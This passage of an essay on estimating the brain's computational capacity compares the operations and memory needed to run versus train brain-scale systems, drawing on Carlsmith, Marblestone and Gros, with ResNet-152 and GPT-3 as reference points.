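The brain also works under limits that a machine doesn't share. Carlsmith's summary lists volume, energy, genome size, the need to grow and maintain every part, and evolution's inability to redesign the whole system from scratch. Some of the brain's complexity may serve only to keep it working. Marblestone's example is a small group of neurons that produces rhythms in crabs' digestive systems. Gene activity in these neurons varies greatly between animals, but the rhythms are much the same, so a model of the rhythms can leave out most of that chemistry.

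These considerations suggest that algorithms more efficient than the brain's are possible, but the coarseness of synapses is poor evidence for how much more efficient they could be. The largest gains in efficiency would have to come from removing redundancy or from a better design, and spine measurements cannot reveal either.

### Running a trained system and training one

The estimates so far are for running a system. Training one takes more operations, though how many more depends on how much use it is compared with. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, takes about 10^10 operations to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. At ten images per second, roughly the speed of human vision, it would classify a billion images in a little over three years, so training took about as many operations as three years of continuous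 use.

A similar calculation for a person starts from the fact that thirty years is about a billion seconds. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain would perform about 10^24 operations by the age of 30. With Carlsmith's full range, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. These totals would be enough for a machine only if it learned from experience as efficiently as a person and started with whatever the genes provide. A less efficient learner could need far more.

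Learning also adds to the operations needed to match the brain. In the models Carlsmith considers, a Hebbian rule takes about 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Synapses with several interacting hidden variables might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith's best guess is that 1 to 100 operations per spike would cover learning, which leaves the overall range unchanged.

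The strongest argument for a higher figure is that hidden variables in synapses may keep changing between spikes. If each synapse had ten such variables and a simulation had to update each one 100 times per second, 10^14 synapses would need at least 10^17 operations per second, even if very few neurons fired. A simulation that only ran synapses that had finished learning could skip these updates.

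Learning also requires more memory. For 100 trillion synapses, models of learning synapses with 9 to 21 bits of state each, including hidden state, would take 113 to 263 terabytes, compared with 50 terabytes for 4-bit weights that no longer change. At the 97 bits per weight used in ordinary training of two-valued networks, the total would be about 1,200 terabytes. The saving from coarse weights is therefore largest in a system that has stopped learning, unlike an animal's brain, which learns throughout life.

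Larger networks take more training too. Gros notes that the total computation for training grows with the square of the number of weights, and speculates that a brain twice the normal size would need 60 years to mature instead of 15. But the larger brain would have twice as many synapses working at once. If that let it perform twice as many operations per second, four times as much computation would take only twice as long, or 30 years.

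Many of the brain's synapses may exist mainly to make learning easier. Marblestone raises the possibility that, once learning is complete, a much smaller computation could approximate what the brain does. If so, a machine trained with as many weights as the brain has synapses could be made smaller before use. Running it might then take far fewer than 10^15 operations per second, though training it would take as much computation as before.
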